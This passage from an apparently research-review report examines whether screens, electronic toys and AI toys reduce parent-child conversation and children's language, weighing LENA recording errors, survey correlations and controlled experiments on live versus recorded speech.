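If turns fell by only 27%, in proportion to adult words, a three-year-old would lose about 18 turns per hour of screen time instead of 68. This figure is a guess and still assumes that the screen causes the loss, but it is close to the 20 lost turns in the invented example of the talking toy.

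### What the recorder misses and what it adds

Software counted the talk in both studies, and its mistakes matter more than usual when a screen is on. Xu, Yapanel and Gray (2009), in *Reliability of the LENA Language Environment Analysis System*, compared the software with human transcribers over 70 hours of recordings. It correctly labelled 82% of adult speech, 76% of the child's speech and 71% of television sound. All three researchers worked for the LENA Foundation, and they tested stretches with a lot of talk between child and adult, so these figures may not apply to an evening in front of the television.

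The software also labelled 8% of television sound as adult speech. An hour of television could therefore add several minutes to the recorded total of adult speech, making displacement look smaller than it is.

Overlapping speech has the opposite effect, because the software leaves it out. Xu and colleagues had people transcribe two complete 12-hour days. The software's word count was within 1% of theirs on the quiet day, but on a noisy day, much of it spent with other children at daycare, it missed 27% of adult words. That happens to match the share of adult words lost per screen minute in the table above. If a loud television masks speech as badly as a group of children does, masking could produce the entire drop even if adults talked as much as usual. One child's day is far too little to show that this happens, but the hand-coding by Brushe and colleagues doesn't rule it out, because they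 coded only the screen sound and took the counts of talk from the software.

LENA's software may not count what a father says when he leans over during a nature programme to point out a penguin, even though he is co-viewing, as experts advise. LENA's defenders reply that speech over noise isn't much use to a small child anyway. *The Effect of LENA (Language ENvironment Analysis) for Children with Hearing Loss* makes this argument, noting that children need speech to stand out from background noise more than adults do. That is reasonable for a conversation across the room, but less convincing for speech this close to the child.

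Automatic counts of conversational turns can also be too high. In *Comparing Automatic and Manual Measures of Parent–Infant Conversational Turns*, Ferjan Ramírez, Hippe and Kuhl (2021) had people listen to parts of the recordings of 70 infants and count the real exchanges. At 6 months, the software found an average of 143 turns and the listeners found 25. At 24 months, the averages were 343 and 207. Many of the extra turns were accidental, as when a baby babbled while a parent was on the phone. The software overcounted more in homes with siblings. The team had picked stretches with a lot of adult speech, which may have made the discrepancy larger than it would be over a whole day.

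The software probably overcounts more in some conditions than in others, which could distort comparisons between days with more and less screen time. *A comparison of automatic and manual measures of turn-taking* (2023), which covered bilingual infants and English-speaking five-year-olds, found that the presence of electronic media contributed to errors in the count.

The overcounting also weakens the finding of no association at 12 months. When Ferjan Ramírez and colleagues studied infants, the software's count of turns correlated only weakly with the real count at 10 months (0.18) and moderately at 14 months (0.60). A measure that noisy could easily miss a real loss of turns among one-year-olds.

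An audio recorder can't detect a parent silently scrolling. The Telethon Kids Institute acknowledges this and concludes that the study probably underestimated technoference. The undetected phone use could also distort the comparison between time with and without screens. When a mother silently reads her email next to her son, the recording shows a quiet stretch with no screen. This makes screen-free time look less talkative, and so makes television look less harmful.

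### Recordings in other homes

Studies elsewhere are smaller, but in some, people count the turns. Lindekugel and Ramírez (2024), in *Contextual Factors of Electronic Media Exposure and Their Effects on Parent–Infant Interactions*, studied 37 Latinx infants in the United States growing up with Spanish and English. People listened to the recordings and noted the type of media, whether it was meant for children, and whether parents used parentese or took turns with the infant. Most of the programming was for adults. Both parentese and turn-taking were less common when media were on, and the size of the difference varied by device.

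The listeners ignored accidental turns, so this is better evidence than an automatic count would be that there is less conversation when a screen is on. It doesn't show how much people would have talked with the screen off. For example, a parent who turns on the television to fold laundry might not have talked much while folding it anyway.

Cycyk and De Anda (2021), in *Media exposure and language experience*, made several recordings in the homes of 30 toddlers from Mexican immigrant families in the United States. They noted whether the media were in Spanish or English and whether the programmes were for adults or children, and looked for links with adult words and conversational turns. Fekonja, Marjanovič-Umek and colleagues (2024), in *Language development in Slovenian toddlers*, cite this study among those in which more media went with less interaction between parents and children. The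 sample is too small to show much about how large the loss is, but it extends the evidence beyond the English-speaking homes that the Australian project recruited.

Fekonja and colleagues recorded 40 Slovenian toddlers aged 16 to 30 months on a weekend day when both parents were at home, and found that media exposure was only marginally related to the number of adult words. But these children had very little screen time, about 18 minutes a day by their parents' account. Their parents were mostly well educated, and all of the children went to preschool full time. The researchers suggest that parents who can get their work done while a child is at preschool may find it easier to limit screens afterwards. If so, low screen time is partly a sign that parents have time to talk. This kind of difference between families also makes the Australian results hard to interpret.

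The 88 nine-month-olds in *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden* heard a median of only 10 minutes of electronic sound in 12 hours, but the number of conversational turns still ranged from 64 to 776 between families. Much of the difference in talk between homes evidently has nothing to do with screens.

Sanchez-Bravo and colleagues ran the most careful recent test in infancy, publishing their hypotheses in advance. They had usable recordings of 117 six-month-olds in the New York area. Babies who were around more electronic media had fewer conversational turns with adults, but the link was no longer distinguishable from chance after the researchers adjusted for family income, the mother's education and other factors. Poorer families used more media, and the difference in turns may have come from the strains of having less money. The study may also have been too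 small to detect a modest effect. People who checked a sample of the recordings agreed only moderately with the software about how long media had been on, and the count of turns is least reliable at six months.

Based on these recordings, adults probably talk somewhat less to toddlers while a screen is on. The evidence is weaker for babies, and the size of the reduction is uncertain at every age.

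### Recording a toy that answers

The software may mistake a device's voice for an adult's, and this error matters more with a talking toy than with television. Television creates false conversational turns only when a child happens to make a sound at the right moment. A toy waits for the child to finish and then replies, so the software is likely to count a turn whenever it mistakes the reply for an adult's.

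The three-year-old in the earlier example has 60 exchanges with a toy in an hour and loses 20 with adults. If the software misclassified 8% of the toy's replies as adult speech, as it did with television sound, it would add about five false turns and hide a quarter of the loss. The error rate might be much higher for a toy with a clear, human-sounding voice held close to the recorder. If it reached a third, the recording would show no loss.

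Newer software may eventually help. Laudańska and colleagues describe free alternatives to LENA that identify speakers or transcribe speech, but report that speech recognition still performs poorly on young children's speech. For now, a study of AI toys would need people to listen to at least a sample of the audio and mark which voice is the toy's.

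## Studies linking screen use to children's language

Dozens of studies have found that children who use screens more have poorer language skills, though the link is weak. Far fewer have tested whether this is because screens displace talk between parents and children. That question matters for AI caregivers because a talking toy can displace conversation as easily as a television can, but may not share television's other faults, such as frantic pacing or programmes meant for adults.

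### Small correlations

Most of these studies report a correlation, r, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no link. Squaring r gives the share of variation that the two measures have in common.

Three research teams have pooled correlations between screen use and children's language. *Associations Between Screen Use and Child Language Skills* (Madigan, McArthur and colleagues, 2020) combined 42 studies with 18,905 participants aged up to 12. *Early Childhood Screen Use Contexts and Cognitive and Psychosocial Outcomes* (Mallawaarachchi, Burley and colleagues, 2024) combined 64 studies of children under six, but its "cognitive" outcomes mix language with academic skills and executive function (the control of attention and behaviour). *Is screen exposure beneficial or detrimental to language development* (Xie, Lu and Lin, 2024) combined 28 studies of children from birth to three.

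| Kind of screen use | Language, up to age 12 | Cognitive skills, under 6 | Language, birth to 3 (direction only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More screen time | −0.14 | – | Negative |
| Watching programmes | – | −0.16 | – |
| Background television | −0.19 | −0.10 | – |
| Educational programmes | 0.13 | – | No clear link |
| Adult watches or uses the screen with the child | 0.16 | 0.14 | Positive |
| Starting to use screens later | 0.17 | – | Positive |

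These correlations are small. At −0.14, screen time and language skills share about 2% of their variation. On a test where one standard deviation is 15 points, a child whose screen time is one standard deviation above average would be expected to score about two points below average. Some of the estimates are also imprecise. Madigan and colleagues had only five studies of background television, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.33 to −0.05.

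Vocabulary may partly be an exception. The UK government asked the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group, a panel of child development specialists, to review the evidence on under-fives. The group's report, *Screen use by children aged under five* (2026), cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Jing and colleagues in which more screen use sometimes went with slightly better vocabulary. The benefits were stronger for interactive formats such as e-books than for television or video. This is compatible with the negative correlations, because a child can learn words from a well-made e-book and still lose out if hours of cartoons replace conversation.

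The advisory group also cites a 2025 meta-analysis by Toledo-Vargas and colleagues, one of several reviews that link parents' use of their own devices around children to more behavioural problems and weaker attention and self-control. Mallawaarachchi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between carers' screen use during children's daily routines and children's social and emotional outcomes. None of these findings is about language, although harm from lost talk ought to be clearest when parents are on their phones.

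### Two-year-olds in England

The best recent British figures come from *Children of the 2020s*, which follows children born in England in the autumn of 2021. Fish, Bernardi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,758 main carers, nearly all mothers, when the children were two. According to the government's January 2026 research brief, the children watched screens for an average of 127 minutes a day, up from 29 minutes at nine months. The carers also marked which of 34 common words their child could say.

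| Children grouped by screen time | Average minutes a day, including games | Share of the 34 words the child could say |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 44 | 65% |
| Second fifth | 86 | 68% |
| Middle fifth | 119 | 59% |
| Fourth fifth | 167 | 58% |
| Highest fifth | 313 | 53% |

The gap between the lightest and heaviest users is 12 percentage points, or about four words. The gap between the richest and poorest families is 15 points. The gap between homes with the most and the least reading, singing, drawing and similar activities is 30 points.

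Government research found only an association between screen time and children's vocabulary, according to Full Fact's *Government research doesn’t prove screen time ‘damages’ toddlers’ speech* (2026). Several news outlets had reported that screens damaged children's vocabulary, and the Guardian, BBC News and the Telegraph later amended their articles.

The association remained, however, when Fish and colleagues adjusted for family income, the carer's education and mental health, home learning activities and several other factors in the full results from February. One standard deviation more viewing then went with about 8% fewer words. For comparison, boys said about 20% fewer words than girls in the same model. A rough calculation from the table gives an unadjusted figure of 8% or 9%, so the adjustments seem to have removed little of the association. This is evidence against income and education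 as the main explanation. But the model didn't include the parents' own verbal ability, which children may inherit, and the same person estimated both the viewing and the vocabulary. A carer who pays close attention to a child's speech might report more words and also allow less television.

Vocabulary was no lower among children in the second-lowest fifth of screen time than in the lowest, and the researchers suggest that keeping two-year-olds below about an hour and a half a day might help most, if screens are the cause. Relying on that threshold would be unwise, because when the team counted only time spent watching and added co-viewing to the model, the curve was no longer statistically significant and a straight line was enough to describe the relationship.

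Vocabulary has also stayed about the same while screen time has grown. In 2013–14, 46% of English two-year-olds were within the World Health Organization's limit of an hour a day, compared with 34% in the new survey. Yet the children in the new survey knew about as many of the 34 words as a group tested between 2017 and 2020. The 2017–2020 group had only 217 children and was probably less diverse, so the comparison can rule out a collapse in vocabulary but not a small decline.

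### Which comes first

The advisory group's findings, published in March 2026, draw on 63 systematic reviews. The group reports that one of its chairs found 48 of these by searching a single database, and that panel members and respondents to a public call supplied the other 15. The 63 include the pooled studies by Madigan, Mallawaarachchi, Xie and their colleagues, which probably share much of their data, so the reviews provide much less evidence than 63 independent ones would.

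The group didn't formally grade the quality of the research, but it noted that the great majority of studies were cross-sectional, measuring everything at a single point in time. It judged that the harms were mostly small and thought they came mainly from children using screens on their own. It found no convincing evidence either way on how AI toys and chatbots affect under-fives.

A cross-sectional study can't show whether screen use slows children's language or children who are slow to talk get more screen time. A two-year-old who can't explain what he wants may have more tantrums, and his parents may use a tablet to calm him. A quiet child may also be easier to leave in front of the television. The advisory group says that few studies have considered whether language problems lead to more screen use. The closest evidence it cites is about concentration and anger. Trouble concentrating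 seems as likely to increase a child's screen use as to result from it, and in one study of anger and screen use, each appeared to increase the other.

Family circumstances may also explain part of the link between screen time and language. In England, two-year-olds in the poorest fifth of families had 179 minutes of screen time a day, against 97 in the richest fifth. Children whose carers had symptoms of depression had 182 minutes, against 135 for other children, and could say fewer words. A tired or depressed parent may talk less whether or not the television is on.

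Researchers can address some of this by measuring the same children repeatedly. They can check whether, among children who spoke equally well at two, those with more screen time have fallen behind by four. They can also check whether poor language at two predicts more screen time later, which would suggest reverse causation. To rule out lasting differences between families, some studies also compare each child only with himself or herself, as Christakis and colleagues did with television.

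The advisory group relied on a few such studies when it concluded that heavy screen use "may causally negatively influence later development and health". In one, Gath and colleagues (2026) followed children in New Zealand and found that problems increased when screen time at age two exceeded about an hour and a half a day. Accounting for family income and parents' education made the link between screens and poor development much smaller but didn't eliminate it. In another, Madigan and colleagues (2019) used a general developmental screening test, so the results aren't specific to language.

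Repeated measurement makes reverse causation less likely, but a change in a family's circumstances can still affect both screen time and language. Suppose a mother returns to full-time work when her son is two, and in the same month his screen time rises and he talks with her less. If his language development then slows, it will look like an effect of screens in a study that tracks only screen time and test scores.

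### Whether lost talk explains the link

In the most direct test of displacement, *Teaching by Listening* (2009), Zimmerman, Gilkerson and colleagues gave LENA recorders to 275 American families with children aged 2 to 48 months and tested the children's language. Children who heard more television had lower scores, even after the researchers adjusted for family background. When they added conversational turns to the model, the link between television and language disappeared, while the link between turns and language stayed about as strong as before.

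Statisticians call this full mediation, and we would expect it if television harmed language only by displacing conversation. But the same pattern would appear if television had no effect on conversation or language, and families who talk little had it on more. The statistical model can't distinguish between these explanations.

Conversational turns include the child's own speech, so they also have a built-in link to the child's test score. Anything with a weaker link to the score, including television, would tend to show a weaker association when analyzed alongside turns.

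An 18-month follow-up of 71 of the families partly answers this, because it accounted for how well each child spoke at the start. Conversation was strongly associated with later improvement, according to UCLA Health's *Conversing helps language development more than reading alone*, and television had no effect in either direction. However, 71 families are too few to detect a small effect of television. The study also used the same recordings as Christakis and colleagues, who found fewer conversational turns when television was audible, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. If the sound of television kept the software from detecting speech, both studies would be affected.

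In *Conversations With Adults Boost Child Language Development, Study Finds*, Zimmerman (2009) says that 100 more conversational turns a day were associated with 1.92 more points on the language test, and 1,000 more adult words with 0.44 more. He describes conversation as about six times as powerful as adult speech alone, but the ratio depends heavily on how the two are compared. The average child in the study heard about 13,000 words and had 400 turns a day. On Zimmerman's figures, 10% more words would be associated with about 0.6 more points, and 10% more turns with about 0.8 more.

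Those figures also make it possible to check whether lost talk is a big enough loss to produce the correlation between screens and language. The calculation is rough, since it combines children of different ages from three countries:

1. The spread of screen time in the English survey implies that one standard deviation is about an hour and a half a day.
2. The Australian recordings gave a literal estimate of 68 lost turns per hour of screen time at age three, and a more cautious guess was 18. Over an hour and a half, that makes between 27 and 102 lost turns.
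3. Each 100 turns a day goes with 1.9 points on Zimmerman's figures, or about 1.2 points on the Australian estimates of what talk does for language.
4. Lost talk should therefore lower the score by between 0.3 and 2 points.

The pooled correlation of −0.14 corresponds to about 2 points, so lost talk could account for anywhere from about a seventh of the link to nearly all of it. The high figure requires a literal reading of the Australian results, which is barely possible, and Zimmerman's estimate, which the child's own speech probably inflates. Lost talk therefore probably explains well under the whole link, and differences between families probably explain much of the rest.

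Simple displacement also fits poorly with the evidence on low screen use. If every minute of screen time replaced some talk, families who used screens a little would interact less than families who didn't use them at all. But when the Education Policy Institute (EPI, 2026) analysed the English children at nine months, parents whose babies had up to two hours of screen time a day reported more pretend play, turn-taking games and singing than parents whose babies had none. According to the advisory group's summary of the analysis, these activities were less common than in either group only when babies had more than three hours a day.

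Families who do a lot with their babies may also include some screen time, so the link between television and singing doesn't show that one causes the other. Still, the result suggests that a modest amount of viewing can fit into parts of the day when there would have been little conversation anyway. In *The Natural Language Environment of 9-Month-Old Infants in Sweden*, electronic sound was also only weakly correlated with conversational turns (−0.125). That correlation could be due to chance, though most of those babies heard very little electronic sound.

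### Parents who join in

In all three sets of pooled results, children do better when an adult uses the screen with them. The advisory group goes further and says that co-viewing "improves language and thinking skills" when the adult talks and asks questions. If the same were true of AI toys, the obvious safeguard would be to have a parent take part.

These correlations are weak evidence that watching with a child improves the child's language. Parents who have time to watch with their child may also talk more at other times, read more books and choose better programmes. The child's language may also influence the parent's decision to stay, because a talkative three-year-old is better company than a silent one. A correlation of 0.16 is small enough that modest differences of this kind could produce all of it.

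*Children of the 2020s* is a better test because it adjusted for many of these differences. About 26% of carers said they mostly watched with their child, 46% sometimes did, and 26% mostly did something else. Fish and colleagues found no sign that watching together weakened the link between screen time and vocabulary. They also found that children whose carers watched with them did not know more words.

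Such comparisons can be misleading. In the same analysis, carers who mostly watched with their child were somewhat more likely to report behavioural problems, although the result was borderline. The more likely explanation is that some parents stay in the room because their child is difficult, not that watching together causes the problems.

Still, the survey recorded only whether the carer watched too. A father who read the football scores beside his daughter might count as co-viewing, even if he never talked to her about what she was watching. The survey therefore casts doubt on the value of simply being there, but provides little evidence about conversation during viewing. Hardly any research separates the two. The advisory group cites a review of 622 studies of young children's screen time, only 7% of which recorded who was with the child. That is also weak evidence for the group's view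 that harm comes mainly from solo use.

The group also says that conversation and joint engagement can "negate" the harm to language, citing two studies. Cycyk and De Anda studied 30 toddlers, and *Growing Up in a Digital World* examined associations between digital media, conversation and vocabulary at age two. Neither study assigned parents to join in, so neither can establish whether joining in helps.

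### A preprint with much larger numbers

*A Sociological Study of Digital Technology Application in Early Childhood* (Diamanti, Vafae Eslahi and Adamopoulos, 2026), a preprint from July, pools studies of children up to five. It reports correlations with children's outcomes of −0.287 for solo use and 0.259 for active co-use. These are nearly twice the size of the earlier estimates and would make an adult's presence look decisive.

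The contrast is much less clear for language. The pooled correlation was 0.009, practically zero, across the 22 studies that the researchers classed as measuring language or vocabulary. Across all 31 studies and all outcomes, it was −0.017. The large figures appear only after the studies are sorted by how adults were involved, so they depend on how that sorting was done.

Much of the classification of studies looks wrong. The solo-use group includes a study of background television's effect on parent-child interaction, which can't be a study of children on their own, and an observation of caregivers and children using mobile devices in fast-food restaurants. The studies of active tablet co-use include Sosa's comparison of different types of toy, which measured communication between parents and infants. The evidence on vocabulary includes a survey of how and why parents guide their children's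 media use.

Some of the figures are also inconsistent. The researchers report a correlation of −0.170 for parents who only restrict screen use, but no study in their list belongs to that category. They also recalculated the overall result 31 times, leaving out a different study each time. This normally gives some results above the original figure and some below it, but theirs all fell between −0.051 and −0.066, below the original −0.017. Their search found 24,739 records in PubMed alone, but only 2,490 records from all the databases remained after they removed duplicates, which would require PubMed to have listed each paper about ten times.

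Even with correct sorting, the comparison would mix surveys of family habits with laboratory experiments in which researchers controlled what the child saw. The earlier correlations of 0.14 and 0.16 for co-use are more trustworthy, though they can't show that a parent's participation helps.

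## Controlled experiments with toys, television and video

In an experiment, the researcher decides when screens are used, whereas families made that choice in the surveys and home recordings. Some experiments also put the same parent and child through every condition. But the sessions are short. In the longest of the main experiments here, each child heard about five hours of speech over four weeks.

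### Toys that talk

Anna Sosa, a speech-language pathologist at Northern Arizona University, studied electronic toys because parents of children with communication delays kept asking her whether to buy them. For a study published in 2016, she delivered toys and LENA recorders to the homes of 26 parents with babies aged 10 to 16 months. Stein's *Which Toys Work Best for Supporting Interactions with Your Child* lists three sets: electronic toys (a baby laptop, a talking farm and a baby mobile phone), traditional toys (a farm animal puzzle, a shape sorter and rubber blocks) and five board books. All three sets covered animals, shapes and colours. Parents played with their babies for 15 minutes twice a day over three days, using each set twice, in random order.

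| Per minute of play | Electronic toys | Traditional toys | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult words | 39.6 | 55.6 | 66.9 |
| Adult words about animals, shapes or colours | 1.9 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Conversational turns | 1.6 | More | More |
| Parent's direct responses to the baby | 1.3 | More | More |

Parents said 29% fewer words with the electronic toys than with the traditional toys, and 41% fewer than with the books. The babies vocalised 2.9 times a minute with the electronic toys, compared with 3.9 with the books. The largest drop was in the words the electronic toys were supposed to teach. Parents said fewer than half as many words about animals, shapes and colours as they did with a puzzle and some blocks, presumably because toys such as the talking farm were already saying those words.

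Some of the drop in talk could be measurement error, since LENA's software can miss speech when a noisy toy drowns it out. But the software doesn't recognise individual words, so people must have counted the animal, shape and colour words by ear, and those fell the most.

The babies still had a lot of conversation with the electronic toys around. They averaged 1.6 turns a minute, a rate of nearly 100 an hour, while the one-year-olds in the Australian recordings averaged 23 an hour over a whole day. The comparison is rough because the whole-day average includes naps. Still, an electronic toy that gets a parent to sit on the floor for 15 minutes may well lead to more talk than there would be with no toy and a busy parent.

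In *Type of Toy and Quantity and Quality of Parent-Infant Communication*, Nir and Domino (2016), two doctors summarising Sosa's study for colleagues, conclude that electronic toys should be discouraged. They admit that the families were not very diverse and that the result may not apply to older toddlers or preschoolers. Sosa also measured only talk, not what the babies learned. In *Ask a Scientist*, an interview with Mongeau (2016), she said that nobody had tested whether children learn colour names from a talking toy. She doubted that they would, because such a toy can't detect what the child is looking at.

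Other experiments found similar results. Wooldridge and Shapka (2012) filmed mothers playing with toddlers and rated the mothers as less responsive when the toys were electronic. Zosh and colleagues (2015) compared electronic shape sorters with traditional ones and found that parents used less spatial language, and less varied language overall, with the electronic kind. This comparison is better controlled than Sosa's in one respect, because two shape sorters invite much the same play, while a baby laptop and a wooden puzzle differ in many ways besides the electronics.

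### Would a toy that waits for an answer do the same?

Sosa offers two explanations for why the parents went quiet. Some told her they felt uncomfortable talking over the toy. She also suspects they stood back because the toy was keeping the baby busy. When the baby pushed a button, something lit up or made a noise, and Kveller's *New Study Proves What Most Parents Already Know About Electronic Toys* quotes her as saying that parents "sort of let the toy interact for them".

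The first explanation probably applies less to a generative AI toy. A talking farm speaks whenever a baby hits it, whereas a conversational toy says a sentence or two and then pauses for the child to answer. A parent could speak during that pause, but one who wants to hear the child's answer will probably stay quiet. If the toy can't tell their voices apart, it may reply to a parent who does speak.

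The second explanation should apply more strongly to AI toys. With a wooden cow, the parent or child has to make the sound. A toy that moos at the press of a button makes it for them, and one that can also answer "why do cows moo?" leaves the parent with even less to do.

However, an AI toy can say something unexpected, and a four-year-old, unlike a ten-month-old, may run to tell her father about it. The effect on talk therefore probably depends on age, and Sosa's result may overstate the loss of talk for preschoolers. Parents still seem likely to talk less around toys that wait for a child to reply, but this is a guess. A fairly cheap experiment could test it by repeating Sosa's procedure with three versions of one soft toy (silent, with buttons, and conversational). Arizona Public Media reports that Sosa wanted someone to repeat the work with newer electronic toys.

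Such an experiment would still measure only how much a toy reduces how much a parent talks when asked to stay and play. It would not measure the talk lost when a talking toy lets the parent leave the room.

### Television in the background

In experiments with background television, the parents are also present. In 2009 Heather Kirkorian and colleagues observed parents with children aged 12, 24 and 36 months, with and without a television on. Parents spent about 20% less time talking to their children while it was on, according to ABC News' *Less TV Brings More Parent-Child Interaction*, and were less active and responsive during play.

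For *The Effects of Background Television* (2014), Kirkorian, Tiffany Pempek and Daniel Anderson later counted the words that 49 parents spoke to toddlers of the same three ages during an hour of play in a laboratory. A programme made for adults played for half of the hour, and the researchers varied which half. The Hill's *Toddlers, television and the troubling 'word gap'* reports that parents said 35 words a minute with the television off and 24 with it on, and that they used eight new words a minute with it off and six with it on.

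That is a drop of 31%, or 660 words an hour, close to the 770 that Christakis and colleagues found in their home recordings. The match is partly coincidence, because the home recordings included hours when no adult was playing with the child. But it makes it more plausible that television itself caused a good part of the loss at home.

Other teams have also found less talk, including Courage and colleagues (2010), who studied babies of 6 and 18 months. Findings differ on whether the remaining talk gets simpler. Tanimura and colleagues (2007) found that when the television was on, parents were more likely to say just "doggy" instead of "the doggy is sleeping", but Pempek's team found no change in the average length of parents' utterances.

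Parents in the 2014 experiment knew that the researchers were interested in play with and without television, which may have influenced them. They also didn't have to cook dinner, as they might at home. Some parents barely notice a television that is always on at home, while others put on a programme they want to watch, so the laboratory figure could be too high or too low for homes.

Background television probably reduces talk mainly by taking the parent's attention. It also interrupts the child's play, as *Effects of screen exposure on young children's cognitive development* notes, which leaves the parent less to comment on. An AI toy is unlikely to captivate adults in the same way, but a device evidently doesn't have to entertain parents to reduce how much they talk. Sosa's toys weren't gripping either, and parents' words still fell by 29%, about as much as with television.

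### Live and recorded speech

How much these losses matter depends partly on whether children can learn from the device's speech instead. Patricia Kuhl's idea of a social gate rests partly on an experiment with nine-month-olds, who are losing the ability to tell apart sounds that their own language doesn't use. *Foreign-Language Experience in Infancy* (Kuhl, Tsao and Liu, 2003) tested whether hearing a foreign language could reverse this decline, and whether a recording would be enough.

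The researchers recruited American babies from homes where everyone spoke only English. Over four weeks, the babies came to the laboratory for 12 sessions of 25 minutes. In one group, Mandarin speakers read to them from picture books and played with puppets and a toy train, making eye contact and using the babies' names. A comparison group did the same things in English. In a second experiment, one new group watched DVDs of the same Mandarin speakers with the same books and toys, and another heard only the soundtrack.

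Afterwards, each baby listened to a repeating Mandarin syllable that sometimes changed to a similar one. A baby who turned at the change saw a mechanical bear bang a drum. Guessing would give a score of 50%.

| What the babies heard | Babies who finished | Attention during sessions (1 to 5) | Score on the Mandarin sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin from a live speaker | 10 | 3.53 | 65.7% |
| English from a live speaker | 11 | 3.59 | 56.7% |
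| Mandarin on video | 15 | 2.79 | No better than the English group |
| Mandarin, sound only | 13 | 1.48 | No better than the English group |

Babies who had heard live Mandarin did about as well as babies in Taiwan who had heard it all their lives. The recordings had no detectable effect, although they contained about 50% more syllables than the live sessions, so the amount of speech does not explain the difference between these babies.

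Kuhl said in a University of Washington release that babies learn such sounds "only if the language is produced by a human". That goes beyond the experiment, because humans also produced the speech on the DVDs. Kuhl and colleagues compared live speech with recorded speech and didn't test machine-generated speech.

A live speaker also differs from a DVD in several ways. The speaker can respond to the baby, and the baby can follow the speaker's gaze to a toy in the room. The babies also paid much more attention to live speakers. Attention can't be the whole explanation, since the video group paid far more attention than the sound-only group and learned no more. Any of the other differences could have mattered, and with 10 to 15 babies in each group, the experiment could not separate them.

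Kuhl and colleagues mention research on birds that makes machines look more promising. Young zebra finches usually need to interact with a tutor to learn a song, but they also learn it when they can play themselves a recording by pressing a key. A device that responds to the learner may therefore be enough for finches. This is limited evidence about children, but it suggests that the DVDs may have failed because they didn't respond to the child, rather than because they weren't alive.

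### Video that answers

Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff tested responsiveness more directly in *Skype Me!* (2014), with 36 children aged 24 to 30 months. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the method. An experimenter taught each child four invented verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. One group met her in person, a second talked to her over video chat, and a third watched a recording of her video chat with a different child. Afterwards the children saw two actions side by side on a screen, and a voice asked which one was meeping.

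Children learned the verbs in person and over video chat but not from the recording. The recording showed the same woman teaching the same words in the same warm, conversational way, and lacked only replies that fitted the child who was watching. Temple University's *Children learn best during real-time interaction, new study finds* concluded that children learn when someone responds promptly and meaningfully, even through a screen.

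*Let's Chat* (Troseth, Strouse and colleagues, 2018) reports a larger experiment, in which a speaker taught 176 toddlers the name of one unfamiliar object, a "modi". She was either in the room or on a screen, and either responded to the child or followed a fixed script. The children then had to pick out the modi four times, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

| How the speaker taught the word | Average score at 24 months | Average score at 30 months |
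|---|---|---|
| In the room, responding | 2.64 (learned) | 3.09 (learned) |
| In the room, following a script | 1.95 | 2.95 (learned) |
| On video, responding | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On video, following a script | 2.18 | 2.00 |

Neither age group reliably learned the word from video, even when the speaker responded to the child, using the child's name and waiting for the child to pay attention. More surprisingly, the 30-month-olds learned the word from a woman in the room who ignored what they did.

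The score of 2.55 for responsive video is less discouraging than it looks. Each cell of the table had only 22 children, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest amount of learning. The task was also harder than Roseberry's. The speaker named an object hidden in a bucket while a different one was in view, so the child had to work out from her gaze which she meant. The child then had to recognise the real object after seeing it on a flat screen, whereas Roseberry's test was on a screen. Roseberry's children also heard each word 12 times and played a warm-up game with the speaker first. Troseth's children had no such game over video, and they took part before video chat was common, so a television that responded to them was unfamiliar.

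Two-year-olds can use what a person on a screen tells them after enough live interaction with that person. In an earlier experiment that Troseth and colleagues describe, a woman on live video chatted with the parent about the child's birthday, played Simon Says and told the child to look for a sticker under the chair. After five minutes of this, 24-month-olds followed her directions in a search task about as well as if she had been in the room.

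An adult sitting beside the child can help too. Troseth and colleagues cite two experiments in which toddlers were more likely to learn words over video chat when the adult next to them had shown them how to respond to the person on screen. In another experiment, parents helped just by pointing out that the objects on the television were the same as the ones in the room. These experiments are better evidence for joining in than the correlations for co-viewing, because the researchers decided what the adult did. In Chalkbeat's *Study* (2019), Troseth gives the example of a parent who sits with a toddler during a video call and asks, "What's grandmother doing?"

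Contingent responses probably help toddlers learn words from a screen, but they don't guarantee learning. The evidence is weakest for babies. *The Role of Talking Faces in Infant Language Learning* points out that the faces in screen experiments with infants almost never adapt to what the infant does.

These experiments also don't show whether a machine could do the responding. A person was behind every reply that helped a child learn, and a person gets both the timing and the meaning right. Both were wrong in Roseberry's recording, so we can't tell which of them the children missed. A machine might answer on time but misunderstand the child. It might also get both right and still teach nothing, if the child doesn't think of a toy as someone who means what they say. In Roseberry's experiment, children who looked more at the speaker's eyes learned more verbs, but a toy with no screen gives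 a child no face to read, and even a plush bear's eyes don't follow anything.

### Months instead of minutes

These experiments are much better evidence of cause than the surveys and home recordings, but only of what happens in the first hour or so. Sosa's families spent 30 minutes in total with each set of toys, and a 15-minute session can't show what parents do later. A parent may go quiet around a new toy to find out what it does, then start talking again in the second week. Or the parent may stop sitting down to play once it's clear that the toy can keep the baby happy. Parents could also make up for lost talk at bath time.

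A trial that changed children's screen use for months and then measured talk or language would be far more informative. Researchers have run many trials on reducing screen time. Of the 63 reviews that the Early Years Screen Time Advisory Group drew on, seven cover attempts to reduce it. They include a meta-analysis by Wu and colleagues (2025) and a review by Rico-González and colleagues (2025), both of randomised trials with preschoolers and both about how to reduce screen time. One of the seven is about the effect on sleep, and none is about talk or language.

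Some trials may have included a vocabulary test. But if one had shown that children's language improved when their screen time fell, the advisory group would presumably have relied on it rather than on studies that only followed children over time.

One reason for the gap may be that a trial that measured language would have to be very large. By the earlier estimates, the talk lost to an hour of screen time a day should lower a child's score on a language test by 0.2 to 1.3 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting even the larger effect, a simple trial would need more than 2,000 children in each group, and every family would have to cut the full hour. If families cut only half an hour, the trial would need about four times as many children.

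Measuring talk would be much easier. If an hour of television lowers turns by a quarter of a standard deviation, as the home recordings suggested, a trial with about 250 children in each group could detect it. A trial of AI toys might be even simpler to run, because handing out a toy is easier than persuading a family to turn off the television.

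## Experiments that put a conversational agent in the adult's place

The video experiments relied on a human speaker. Other researchers have replaced that person with a conversational agent, which is software that holds a spoken exchange. Most of their trials involve reading aloud, because a good method for getting a child to talk about a book already exists and is simple enough to script.

### How an agent reads with a child

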